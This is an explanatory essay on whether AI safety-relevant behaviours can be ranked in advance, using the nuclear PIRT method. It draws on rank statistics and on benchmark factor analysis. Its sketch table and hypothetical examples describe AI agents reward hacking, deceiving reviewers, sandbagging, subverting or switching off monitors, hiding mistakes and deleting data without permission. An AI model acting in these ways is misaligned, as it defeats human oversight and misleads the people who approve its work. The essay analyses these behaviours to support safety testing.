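# Can AI behaviour be ranked in advance if it changes with every model generation?

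## How reactor engineers rank phenomena, and what a ranking of AI behaviour would list

A phenomena identification and ranking table, or PIRT, lists the physical processes that could decide whether a nuclear reactor stays safe in a particular accident. A "phenomenon" can be any distinct process or behaviour that affects safety, such as water boiling in a fuel channel. A panel of experts draws up the list and ranks each phenomenon by its importance to safety. Engineers then use the ranks to choose what to test and what to model carefully. American engineers devised the method in the late 1980s, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since used it on many questions about reactors and their fuel.

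AI models can also behave in ways that affect safety, such as cheating on a task they cannot complete or hiding a mistake from the person they work for. A panel could in principle list such behaviours and rank them before anyone decides which tests to run. One objection is that boiling water obeys fixed physical laws, whereas AI behaviour can change each time a developer trains a new model. Whether this objection holds depends on what exactly a reactor panel ranks and what makes it start the ranking again.

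### Why engineers rank at all

Engineers can't break the main coolant pipe of a working power reactor to see what happens, so they test smaller models of the plant, with the power, volume, height or pressure scaled down, and use computer codes to extrapolate the results to full size. According to the *State of the art report on scaling in system thermal hydraulics*, the difficulty is demonstrating that the model behaves like the real plant.

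*Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes a check of one computer code against tests of emergency cooling water, which has to reach the bottom of the reactor vessel after a pipe breaks. The test rigs ranged from one-fifteenth scale to full scale. The code predicted too much water at the small scales and too little at full scale, so an engineer who had only the small rigs would have got the direction of the full-scale error wrong. Engineers had a full-scale rig for this part of the vessel, but there is none for a whole power plant in a whole accident.

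*Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US* describes how regulators began with experience from small reactors, found that it could not be applied to larger ones, and in 1974 dealt with the uncertainty by imposing rules that required conservative assumptions in every calculation. Boyack and colleagues recount that when analysts removed a handful of these assumptions one by one, the calculated peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding late in the accident fell by about 700°F. In 1988 the NRC changed the rules to let plant operators use realistic calculations, provided that they also stated how uncertain those calculations were.

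Engineers use ranking to meet this condition. A pipe break sets off dozens of processes, and working out the uncertainty in every one would cost too much. It would also be wasteful, because the plant's behaviour depends heavily on some and hardly at all on others. The NRC and its contractors therefore built a fourteen-step procedure called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU). The first three steps produce the PIRT, and the other eleven concentrate on the processes that ranked high.

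In the first demonstration, on a Westinghouse power reactor, the experts' short list had six entries, including the flow out of the break and the heat stored in the fuel. Analysts then calculated 184 peak temperatures under varied conditions. After adding margins for effects that the code handled badly, they put the 95th-percentile peak at 1,572°F, below the legal limit of 2,200°F. These results depend on the ranking being roughly right, because a process that the panel wrongly ranks low gets little attention in later steps.

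### A pipe break at the L-Reactor

In a smaller example from 1989, *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, Hanson, Wilson and colleagues applied the method to the L-Reactor at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The reactor made nuclear materials for the US government, not electricity.

The engineers first fixed the scenario, in which one of the reactor's main pipes breaks clean through and coolant pours out of both ends. The reactor had six cooling loops, each carrying about 25,000 gallons a minute into a shallow chamber above the core (the water plenum). The water then ran down through the fuel. Four of the loops could also take emergency water. In the scenario, the break is in one of those four and injection fails in another, so only two can supply emergency water.

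They then divided the accident into two phases. In the first, which lasts roughly two seconds, flow to the worst-placed fuel drops before the reactor has shut down. The flow can also become unstable, causing local melting if nothing stops it. The second is the emergency cooling phase. Air starts to enter the system at about 12 seconds, emergency flow peaks at about 25 seconds, and eventually the water coming in balances the water going out.

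Next they specified the plant. Hanson and colleagues explain that the processes themselves may differ from one plant design to another. Savannah River's reactors were one family among several US designs, and production reactors differed in the direction of flow, the number of loops and the design of the fuel.

The panel also needed a safety criterion, the outcome against which to judge each phenomenon's importance. For the first two seconds it had four candidates. The most lenient required only that the core keep a shape that water could still cool, but suitable experimental data were unlikely to exist. The strictest was the first formation of bubbles on the fuel surface, which had plenty of data but would have restricted the reactor's power needlessly. The experts chose the onset of significant voids, the point at which steam begins to take up a substantial share of the channel, partly because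 data for it existed or soon would. For the emergency cooling phase they chose dry-out, when the fuel surface loses its liquid water, and defined it cautiously as a wall temperature 10°C above boiling point.

Each panel then divided the reactor into components (such as the fuel assembly, water plenum, pumps and the break), ranked the components, listed the plausible phenomena in each, and ranked those.

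To turn such judgements into numbers, the panels used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare two things at a time. Dimenna and Larson (1990), in *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems*, explain it with the example of buying a car. Suppose a buyer rates price 4 times as important as comfort and 3 times as important as dealer service, and comfort twice as important as service. These ratings go into a square matrix *A*, with each reverse comparison entered as the reciprocal (comfort against price is 1/4). The weights *w* solve *Aw* = λ*w* for the largest λ, which gives 0.63 for price, 0.22 for comfort and 0.15 for service.

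The same λ also measures consistency. It equals 3 when the ratings of three items are perfectly consistent. This buyer's λ is about 3.1, because the first two ratings imply that service matters more than comfort, while the third puts comfort above service. In a reactor table, a phenomenon's importance to the whole system is its weight within its component multiplied by the component's weight. Hanson and colleagues rescaled the results to run from 1 to 9, with 1–3 as low, 4–6 as medium and 7–9 as high.

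The arithmetic adds no evidence, and Dimenna and Larson acknowledge that the whole method relies on engineering judgement. They also found that the choice of numerical scale can change the ranking. When they put the same verbal judgements on a five-point scale instead of a nine-point one, the two lower-placed cars swapped places. They advise against reading much into small differences between ranks.

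### Settling disputes

Three panels ranked the L-Reactor's phenomena separately. One was a technical group with members from universities, industry and national laboratories, another consisted of senior analysts at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, and the third came from Savannah River's own laboratory. The technical group then compared the three tables. It treated differences as insignificant if the ranks all fell in the same band or within a point of each other. It tried to settle larger differences by argument. When that failed, it kept the phenomenon in the table and gave it the highest of the disputed ranks.

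The paper's records of these arguments show why the panels changed their rankings. The panels ranked flashing, the sudden boiling of water as its pressure drops, at 8, 9 and 3. The 3 came from Savannah River's experts, who doubted that flashing would happen in the first two seconds. They agreed to rank it high until somebody could confirm whether it would, and its final rank was 9. The Idaho panel lowered its rank for the pressure distribution in the water plenum from 9 to 6 after concluding that trouble with a computer code in a different task had influenced its view. Savannah River had given a 9 to a flow effect in the control rod housings, largely because the same effect occurred in many components, but the final rank was 2.

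So experts with much the same data could differ by six or seven points out of nine before any hardware had changed. Hanson and colleagues take these differences as a sign that the panels worked independently. But the panels were not fully independent. The technical group produced one of the three tables and also judged between them, and three of its seven named members worked at the Idaho laboratory that supplied another panel.

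Giving disputed items the highest rank also makes poorly understood items look important. The NRC's 2002 *Burnup Credit PIRT Report*, on the transport of spent fuel, describes the same fault in earlier exercises generally, saying that experts tended to assign high importance to whatever they understood poorly. To avoid this, its panel first ranked each phenomenon's importance and then separately marked it as known, partially known or unknown. Three topics came out as important and comparatively little understood, and more research would be most useful on those. A panel on AI would need the second score even more, since without it nearly every phenomenon might be ranked at the top.

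### The same reactor, a few seconds later

After the disputes, the group had two final tables, one for each phase. Hanson and colleagues call phenomena ranked 5 or above dominant, and these made up about 27% of the plausible ones. Some phenomena appear in both tables, so one can compare their ranks in the first two seconds with their ranks during the emergency cooling that followed.

| Phenomenon | First two seconds | Emergency cooling |
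|---|---|---|
| Flow distribution within the fuel | 7 | 9 |
| Pump performance | 5 | 7 |
| Effect of the ribs in the fuel channels | 2 | 6 |
| Pressure distribution in the water plenum | 6 | 5 |
| Water flow out of the break | 7 | 3 |
| Flashing in the fuel | 9 | not listed |
| Boiling at the fuel surface | 9 | not listed |
| Water level in the plenum | not listed | 8 |

Flow distribution rises from 7 to 9, which is among the weaker changes here. Both ranks are high, and the difference would not count as significant under the panels' own rule for comparing scores. Neither would the one-point fall in plenum pressure. But break flow drops from high to low, the ribs rise from low to medium, and pump performance rises from medium to high. The two phenomena that tied for first place in the opening seconds are absent from the later table.

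Some of these changes in rank may come from the safety criterion rather than the physics, because the criterion also changed, from significant voids to dry-out. The paper offers no way to separate the two effects. This matters little to anyone using the table, because a rank applies only to a phenomenon in a particular plant, during a particular phase of a particular accident, and measured against a particular outcome. Here it changed within seconds in a single reactor. Similarly, in the Westinghouse demonstration, steam binding (steam holding back the returning coolant) was important only while the core was refilling with water.

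### When the fuel changes

Engineers also redo their rankings when the hardware changes. The 2002 burnup report says a phenomenon's importance depends on the specific hardware and conditions. It recommends finishing a table for one configuration before asking how far it applies to related ones, because panels that tried to handle several at once got bogged down.

The NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* lists three new exercises on reactor fuel that the agency sponsored between 2019 and 2024. The physics had not changed, but the industry was developing accident-tolerant fuels, which should withstand a loss of cooling for longer, and wanted to enrich fuel further and keep it in the reactor longer to extract more energy. The first exercise, on fuel cladding with a chromium coating, took place in April 2019, and its report was ready in June. The second ran from September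 2020 to April 2021 and covered severe accidents involving the new fuel types, heavier use, or enrichment above 5%. The third ran from October 2023 to March 2024, with a report in May, and covered how heavily used fuel breaks up and scatters in an accident.

The three exercises each took between one month and about eight, not counting the report. Each began with a literature review, and the NRC notes that the scope and depth vary with how far the new fuel departs from current practice and how mature it is. None of the exercises rescored an old table row by row, so they don't show how many ranks the new fuels would have changed. But the NRC evidently did not think its existing tables answered the new questions. It was considering further exercises on the storage and transport of spent fuel with the new claddings.

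### What an AI table might contain

The AI models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts. A network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has, how many there are and how they connect. The developer first trains the network on a very large body of text, code and often images (the training data), mostly by having it predict what comes next. This produces a model that contains a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good work and rewards it for answers that people or automatic graders score highly, which shapes how it behaves towards users and in tasks. A model generation is a newly trained or substantially retrained model that replaces an earlier one from the same developer. Architecture, training data and post-training can all change from one generation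 to the next.

A capability is something a model can do when it tries. A propensity (or disposition) is how often it behaves in a given way when it could do otherwise. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never write one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds the same distinction in regulatory frameworks, with offensive hacking as an example of a capability and hallucination, the confident invention of facts, as an example of a propensity. It adds affordances, roughly the tools and access a model has in a given setting. In reactor terms, these belong to the plant and the scenario, since a model without a network connection cannot break into a server, however skilled it is. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the safety framework of the developer xAI also separates propensities, such as deceiving the user, from capabilities with dangerous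 uses.

The rows below are a sketch based on a hypothetical scenario. A company gives an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) a week of maintenance work on the company's code. The agent may edit the code but not release it. An automatic monitor watches the agent, and an employee approves each release. The safety criterion is whether a harmful change reaches customers unnoticed. The definitions in the first five rows come from a list of failure modes in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), and the sixth row is a capability. The last column gives plausible ways a harmful change could reach customers unnoticed.

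| Phenomenon | Kind | What the model does | How it could matter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Propensity | Satisfies the literal test and violates the spirit of the task | Faulty code passes its checks |
| Deception | Propensity | Misrepresents its actions, knowledge or intent | The employee approves a change on a false account of it |
| Oversight subversion | Propensity | Disables, evades or weakens oversight | The monitor misses the change |
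| Sandbagging | Propensity | Deliberately performs below its ability, especially in tests | The company sets its safeguards too low |
| Hallucination | Propensity | Confidently fabricates plausible information | A repair relies on invented facts about the software |
| Offensive hacking | Capability | Finds and exploits security flaws | The agent obtains permission to release code itself |

The table has no column of ranks because a panel would have to supply the ranks. The panel would probably need more than one column, since sandbagging matters before the work starts, while the company is still testing the model, and subverting the monitor matters during the week itself. The panel would also have to separate causes from effects, as the reactor procedure requires. If the criterion were "the agent escapes oversight", oversight subversion would be the accident itself, so it could not also be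 a row in the table.

The format also works outside physics. *Study of a methodology of identifying important research problems* (2014) describes how Japanese researchers used it to rank research problems in ultrasonic crack detection, and Coles, Short and colleagues (2020), in *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Exercise*, ranked operating states and types of outage at a power plant. Dividing an AI system into components is harder. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an analyst can split a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but cannot easily do the same with a neural network. A panel ranking AI behaviour might have to treat the model as one large component and list the monitor, the tools and the human reviewer as the others, in which case most of the rows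 would fall under the model.

### What exists already

Nobody appears to have published a PIRT for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day). Wisakanto and colleagues come closest in method. They adapt a different nuclear technique, probabilistic risk assessment, and provide a workbook in which assessors trace paths from a system's features to harm in society, with rough bands for likelihood and severity. This produces risk estimates, whereas a PIRT would rank behaviours to study.

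*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve AI developers' safety frameworks and found that none of the companies published probability or severity scores for prioritising the risks they had identified. Nine of the twelve monitored two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and most didn't explain why they chose those areas over others.

The nearest thing to an expert ranking is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from a project led from MIT and the University of Queensland. The project surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025, using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw what the others had written, and could revise their answers. They rated severity over a five-year horizon, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).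 Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied at 3.49, followed by power centralisation at 3.47 and false information at 3.44.

Most of these are harms, or conditions in society that lead to harm, rather than things a model does. Developers are the ones who compete, and overreliance, as MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines it, happens when users trust an AI system too much or become dependent on it. The row for dangerous capabilities comes closer to model behaviour, but it groups together deception, persuasion, hacking, weapons development and several other abilities, which a tester choosing what to examine first would want separated.

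The study does show how much a ranking depends on the question asked. Overreliance came 20th out of 24 for severity, but 8th when the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. Part of that gap may be due to who answered, since experts rated severity only within their own fields, while everyone answered the question about concern. Still, a panel that left its criterion vague could see similar swings. The experts also judged AI as a whole across society, not a particular model, so we can't tell from their answers whether a ranking of one model's behaviours would hold for its successor.

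## The argument that AI behaviour changes too much to be ranked in advance

Suppose a panel ranks the behaviours of an AI agent, and a few months later the developer replaces the model that runs it. A sceptic might say that the table is now out of date, and that any table drawn up before a model exists is guesswork. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A ranking made in advance helps only if it carries over, meaning that it still holds for the later model.
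2. Reactor phenomena obey laws that do not change from one design to the next.
3. An AI model's dispositions depend on its architecture, training data and post-training, and developers change all of these.
4. Nobody knows a law that links those inputs to the dispositions that come out.

If all this is right, each generation needs a new ranking, and nobody can make one for a model that doesn't yet exist.

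Reactor engineers draw up new ranking tables when the plant or the fuel changes, so needing a new ranking for each generation would not make AI unusual. But engineers also rank phenomena for reactors that exist only as designs, so AI would differ from reactors if its behaviour could not be ranked in advance. *Development of phenomena identification and ranking table* describes such a table for Westinghouse's lead-cooled fast reactor. Making it was one of the first tasks in a safety programme that also covered computer codes and experiments.

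No single author appears to have put the four premises together as an objection to ranking AI behaviour, but parts of the argument are decades old.

### Physics, software and AI

The software engineer Fred Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, predicted that no single invention would make software development ten times more productive or reliable within a decade. He reasoned partly from a contrast with physics. Physicists also study very complicated things, but they believe that unifying principles lie underneath. Brooks thought programmers could not rely on such principles, because much of the complexity they face is arbitrary and comes from having to fit a program to other systems that different people designed in different ways. He also argued that physics progressed for three centuries using simplified models that left out inessential details, whereas the details of software are essential.

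This applies fairly well to the tools and permissions that a company gives an AI agent, which differ between companies for no deep reason, but less well to the model itself. Brooks observed that no two parts of a program are alike, since programmers merge similar parts into one, so a bigger program needs more different parts. A neural network is closer to the opposite, since it repeats a few kinds of layer many times. Its complexity is in the numbers that training adjusts, which nobody designed. Whether those numbers produce regular behaviour has to be tested and can't be inferred from an argument about human designers.

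Brooks also saw some use in past experience with software. In the essay, he imagines an automated adviser for software testers that would, among other things, record how often each type of bug occurs. Those frequencies would amount to a rough ranking made without any law.

Several writers have since compared AI with nuclear engineering. The forum post *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software* comes closest to combining Brooks's subject with the reactor comparison. According to the post, reactors are based on well-understood theory and engineers stress-test every component, whereas nobody can review or debug the software inside a trained network.

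In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect disaster if AI development continues on its present course, compare AI with the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi ordered a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the radioactivity would now climb without levelling off. It doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, reaching some 16,000 times its starting level before Fermi shut the pile down. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as that.

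Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, repeats a finding from the research literature that there is no established theory of how deep learning models will behave on cases that were not in their training data. He proposes changing the technology, with $1.5 billion of public research over five years into systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. A document from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, on using AI in nuclear plants is milder, describing hazard analysis of current AI as very difficult because nobody has specified the expected behaviour and the decision-making is opaque.

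Writers on regulation are more hopeful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to borrow risk thresholds, liability law and incident reporting from the nuclear industry, and finds this branch of the literature quite optimistic. That may be because a liability rule, unlike a ranking, can work without anyone knowing in advance which behaviour will cause the harm.

Most of the pessimists' complaints are about opacity, which is a separate problem from change. If a developer froze a model for ten years, the model would stay just as opaque, but testers could count how often it cheated or lied, and a panel could rank the results. Opacity harms a ranking most when the model changes, because nobody can then predict the effects of the change.

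### What "non-stationary" means

A series of measurements is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time. Imperial College London's *Time Series* gives the example of a resting heart rate, which varies slightly around a constant average. If the person starts running, the average rises and the series is no longer stationary.

The strict definition requires every statistical property to stay the same over time. For any set of times t₁, …, tₖ and any shift h, the values at t₁, …, tₖ must have the same joint probability distribution as the values at t₁ + h, …, tₖ + h. Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* notes that this is too strict for everyday work. Statisticians often require only a constant mean, a constant variance and a constant autocovariance (a measure of how closely values a given time apart move together).

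For AI, one can replace time with the model generation g, and the single measurement with a list of rates (r₁, …, rₙ), one for each of n behaviours under the same tests. The series is stationary if the probability distribution of these rates is the same for every g, and non-stationary if it changes between generations. Developers retrain models partly to change their behaviour, so one should expect the series to be non-stationary.

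But a ranking doesn't need stationarity. If every rate halves with each generation, the series is non-stationary because the average keeps falling, but the behaviours stay in the same order. Stationarity doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. If each generation's rates are a fresh random draw, with every behaviour drawn from the same distribution, the series is stationary but the old order doesn't help predict the new one. So showing that AI behaviour is non-stationary does not show that rankings fail to carry over, which can only be checked by comparing the order across generations.

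### Four kinds of change

Saying that a model's behaviour "changes" can mean at least four things:

- Behaviours become more or less frequent.
- Their order changes.
- The list changes, because a new behaviour appears or an old one disappears.
- A behaviour keeps its name but has a different cause.

In a hypothetical example, an old model deletes data without permission 40 times per 100,000 uses, cheats on a test 20 times, hides a mistake 10 times and invents a source 5 times. If its successor does each of these half as often, the rates fall to 20, 10, 5 and 2.5, but the ranking by frequency stays the same.

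Suppose instead that the most and least frequent behaviours trade places, so that the new model deletes data 5 times and invents sources 40 times. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two orders agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for a complete reversal. Its formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places each item has moved and n is the number of items. Here two items have moved three places each and the other two have not moved, so Σd² = 18 and ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. A random ranking would score 0 on average, so the old ranking predicts the new order worse than chance.

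But a panel judging importance to safety would consider harm as well as frequency, since deleting a customer's data does far more damage than inventing a source. The table below multiplies each behaviour's rate by an assigned harm per occurrence.

| Behaviour | Harm each time | Old rate | Old expected harm | New rate | New expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | 1,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
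| Cheating on a test | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Hiding a mistake | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Inventing a source | 1 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |

The order by expected harm is the same before and after the swap to the new model. This is because each behaviour had 20 times the expected harm of the one below it in the old model, and the swap changed no rate by more than a factor of eight.

This depends on the harms being far apart. With harms of 10, 5, 2 and 1, the same swap would rank cheating above deleting data and inventing sources above hiding mistakes. The correlation would then be 0.6. The harms also have to stay constant, but they depend partly on the agent's tools and access.

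Suppose the new model sometimes switches off its monitor, which the old one never did. If this happens only twice per 100,000 uses but does 10,000 units of harm each time, the expected harm is 20,000 and the behaviour ranks first. The correlation for the four original behaviours is still 1, because the calculation leaves out any behaviour with no old rank. A panel that relied on the correlation alone would conclude that its old table still held, even though the table lacks the behaviour that now ranks first.

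A change in the cause of a behaviour is harder to spot because it may not alter any number in the table. Perhaps the old model cheated on tests because it misread the instructions, and the new one cheats because its training rewarded passing, but the rate is 20 in both cases. Clearer instructions would have helped with the old model but may do nothing for the new one, which may also cheat on different tasks. The rank would still apply to the new model, but the tests and remedies that the panel had based on it might not.

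### Ranking behaviours and ranking models

A PIRT for AI would compare behaviours within one model, to decide for instance whether cheating deserves more attention than deception. Most AI studies instead compare models on one behaviour. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) is typical. It tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, and the overall misconduct rate fell in five families and rose in four. This is good evidence that a newer model can behave worse than its predecessor, but a single rate per model can't show whether the ranking of behaviours changed between generations.

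Psychologists call these two comparisons *rank-order* stability and *ipsative* stability. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, gives an example of each. Rank-order stability is about whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and ipsative stability is about whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. Psychologists usually measure rank-order stability by comparing the same people at two points in time. The study instead compared language models across five contexts, calculating a Spearman correlation for each pair of contexts and averaging them.

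Either kind of stability can exist without the other. For example, we could count how often models from two developers, X and Y, cheat and lie in 1,000 tasks.

| | X cheats | X lies | Y cheats | Y lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old models | 10 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| New models, if the order of behaviours flips | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| New models, if the order of developers flips | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

In the middle row, X is still worse than Y on both behaviours, so a ranking of developers would not change. But both models now lie more often than they cheat, so a PIRT that ranked cheating first by frequency would be wrong for both. In the bottom row, Y has become the worse developer, but both models still cheat more often than they lie, so the PIRT would still be right.

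People can keep their place relative to others on a symptom even while its average level rises or falls, according to *Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders*. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity* followed Spanish adolescents from age 12 to 15 and correlated each one's earlier personality profile with the later one. The average correlation was 0.49, but individual correlations ranged from −0.52 to 0.80. If AI models varied as much, a respectable average across many developers would give little reassurance to a panel assessing one particular model.

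Hamaker (2025) explains in *Stationarity* that generalising from a population to an individual requires a property called ergodicity, and that stationarity is one of the two fundamental requirements for ergodicity. A pattern across many AI models therefore can't be assumed to describe the history of one developer's models.

The parallel with psychology is incomplete. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* lists changes in average level, in people's rank order and in individual profiles, as well as differences in how much people change. None of these covers a trait that did not exist at the first measurement. A panel on AI would have to allow for such traits.

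### How well the premises hold up

The relative importance of phenomena in a reactor can change even though the physics stays the same. In the L-Reactor tables of Hanson and colleagues, flow out of the break went from high importance to low within seconds. Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues (2023) treat such shifts as normal in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications*, and explain that the quantities engineers try to match between a test rig and the plant also change when importance shifts.

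Fixed laws don't guarantee a complete list of phenomena either. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the Castle Bravo bomb test, which had three times the expected yield because its designers did not know that the lithium-7 in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Their list was incomplete even though the laws of physics had not changed. Reactor engineers therefore benefit from how much they know about the laws, and the permanence of the laws matters mainly because it keeps that knowledge from going out of date.

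Developers also change the architecture, data and post-training, but this doesn't necessarily reorder the behaviours, as the halving example showed. Successive models also aren't independent of each other. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, describes how learned changes can outlast later training, or reach a successor through data that an earlier model generated. If dispositions pass down like this, their order might too. According to the survey, however, a learned change can also affect behaviour well beyond the tasks that introduced it. Training a model to stop cheating on tests might make it hide mistakes more or less often.

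Rankings in other fields can be stable despite constant change. In *Dynamics of ranking*, Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues (2022) followed 30 rankings, including universities by academic score and English words by frequency. In lists that many new items kept entering, only the top was stable. In lists with few new items, the top and bottom were about equally stable. The researchers reproduced these patterns with two random processes: displacement, which moves an item to another rank, and replacement, which swaps an item for a new one.

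In the study's model, the chance that an item has not been replaced after time t is e^(−νt), where ν is the replacement rate. If rows in a table of AI behaviours were replaced at a rate of 0.1 per generation, about 61% of the original rows would remain after five generations. That rate is made up, and none of the 30 lists in the study was a table of dangers. The study shows that the top of a list can stay stable while everything below it changes, but it doesn't show whether this is true of AI behaviour.

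The objection that no law links training to dispositions is harder to dismiss, and Carchidi's point about generalisation supports it. Still, a panel only has to sort behaviours into high, medium and low, not predict exact rates, and partial regularities may be enough for that. Yudkowsky and Soares unintentionally supply an example. They imagine a scientist who lacks Fermi's theory but sees how the power jumps when the bricks come together. The scientist recognises a self-reinforcing process and concludes that a big enough pile could explode, without being able to say how big. That would justify a rank of "high". A method that forecast even one or two behaviours from the training data would help in the same way. However, nobody knows in advance where a partial regularity will stop holding.

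An advance ranking can help even if only part of it carries over to the next generation of models. A new panel can start by questioning the old table and spend its time on the rows that look doubtful. If the top few rows still hold, errors further down may not matter much. But an old table can also mislead, since a behaviour wrongly left near the bottom may go untested. How useful the table is depends on how much of it carries over, and especially on whether any behaviour has moved up from the bottom.

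### What reactor engineers keep when a ranking changes

When a reactor ranking stops applying, engineers can still work out a new one. They have equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which hold in any plant, and measured values for what the equations leave open, such as the friction and heat transfer in a given kind of flow. They also have scaling rules for applying results from a small rig to a large plant.

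Some methods derive a ranking directly from the equations. In hierarchical two-tiered scaling, which Mascari and colleagues describe, engineers divide the plant into subsystems, components and processes. For each process, they estimate a characteristic frequency ω, roughly how fast it can change conditions in its part of the plant, and a response time τ, based on how quickly coolant flows through that part. The product Π = ωτ indicates how much the process can change those conditions in the time available.

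Suppose coolant crosses a vessel in 10 seconds. If heat loss through the wall has a frequency of 0.01 per second and boiling has one of 0.5 per second (again, invented numbers), their values of Π are 0.1 and 5, so boiling ranks far higher. For a design with a different vessel, the engineers recalculate with the new dimensions before anyone builds it. They then analyse the most important local processes more closely. A related method, fractional scaling analysis, ranks components and phenomena by their effect on the safety criterion.

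Scaling rules can also identify the size below which a small test no longer represents the full-scale system. Surface tension affects water much more in a narrow channel than in a wide one. Mascari and colleagues report that it stops mattering once a dimensionless measure of the diameter exceeds about 32 to 40, which gives designers a minimum channel size for a test rig.

Reactor engineers can't derive everything. Many of their formulas for mixtures of steam and water are fitted to data, often from small pipes carrying air and water at low pressure. The emergency cooling tests showed that engineers can't always extrapolate from small rigs either. Mascari and colleagues state that scaling analysis works only while the underlying physics stays the same, and that nuclear engineers still disagree about how much distortion is acceptable.

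A panel on AI has less to work with, because it has no equation that predicts the order of behaviours from a description of the next model's training, and no equivalent of the minimum diameter to show when results from an older or smaller model stop applying. When engineers can't derive a formula, they collect measurements and look for a pattern. The panel can do the same by giving successive models the same tests and checking how much of the order stays the same.

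## Whether capability rankings survive a new model generation

Researchers have already done much of this measuring for capabilities by giving hundreds of models the same benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Statisticians describe this pattern with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. A general factor doesn't measure the order of the capabilities, so a panel can't use it to infer that this order will stay the same from one generation to the next, even if all capabilities rise together.

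### How factor analysis works

The analyst starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per test. Because the tests use different scales, the analyst subtracts each test's average from its scores and divides by its standard deviation, so that every column has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst then calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates and looks for a small number of hidden scores, called factors, that would produce those correlations.

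With a single factor, one model's score on one test is z = λf + e, where z is the standardised score and f is the model's general score. The loading, λ, is how strongly the test depends on the general score, and e is the part of the score specific to that test. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for the first test and 64% for the second.

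Psychologists have used the method since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores.

### The general factor in AI models

The figure for AI models is higher. Ilić and Gignac examined 591 language models on twelve tests in 2024, and according to Krakauer, the leading factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

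Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, with 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. Four benchmarks imitate paid work, such as multi-step banking tasks, and the other eight cover areas such as scientific knowledge, coding and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and Zhu's main results all come from those 96.

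Zhu compared the data with tables of random numbers of the same size to decide how many factors the data support. The strongest dimension in the real data had an eigenvalue (a measure of strength) of 9.53, above the cut-off of 1.79 from the random tables. The second had 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57, so the data support only one factor. A single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to have something to compare. Their squared loadings added up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor accounts for 7.79/10.45, or 74.5%, of the common variance.

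Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.505), so Zhu removed the part of every test score that release date could predict and ran the analysis again. The factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6%, but would have collapsed if the factor were only a trend over time. However, the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so it isn't clear from the 96 configurations that the share fell at all. When Zhu kept only one row per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

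Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, addresses the same problem by accounting for model size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kearns argues that psychologists' methods don't account for size because people have no equivalent, so a factor extracted from AI scores is often just a proxy for size. In Kearns's alternative statistical model, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence test scores, with some measurement error. When Kearns fitted this model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared. Zhu reports that the average correlation between Kearns's tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once the effect of size was removed.

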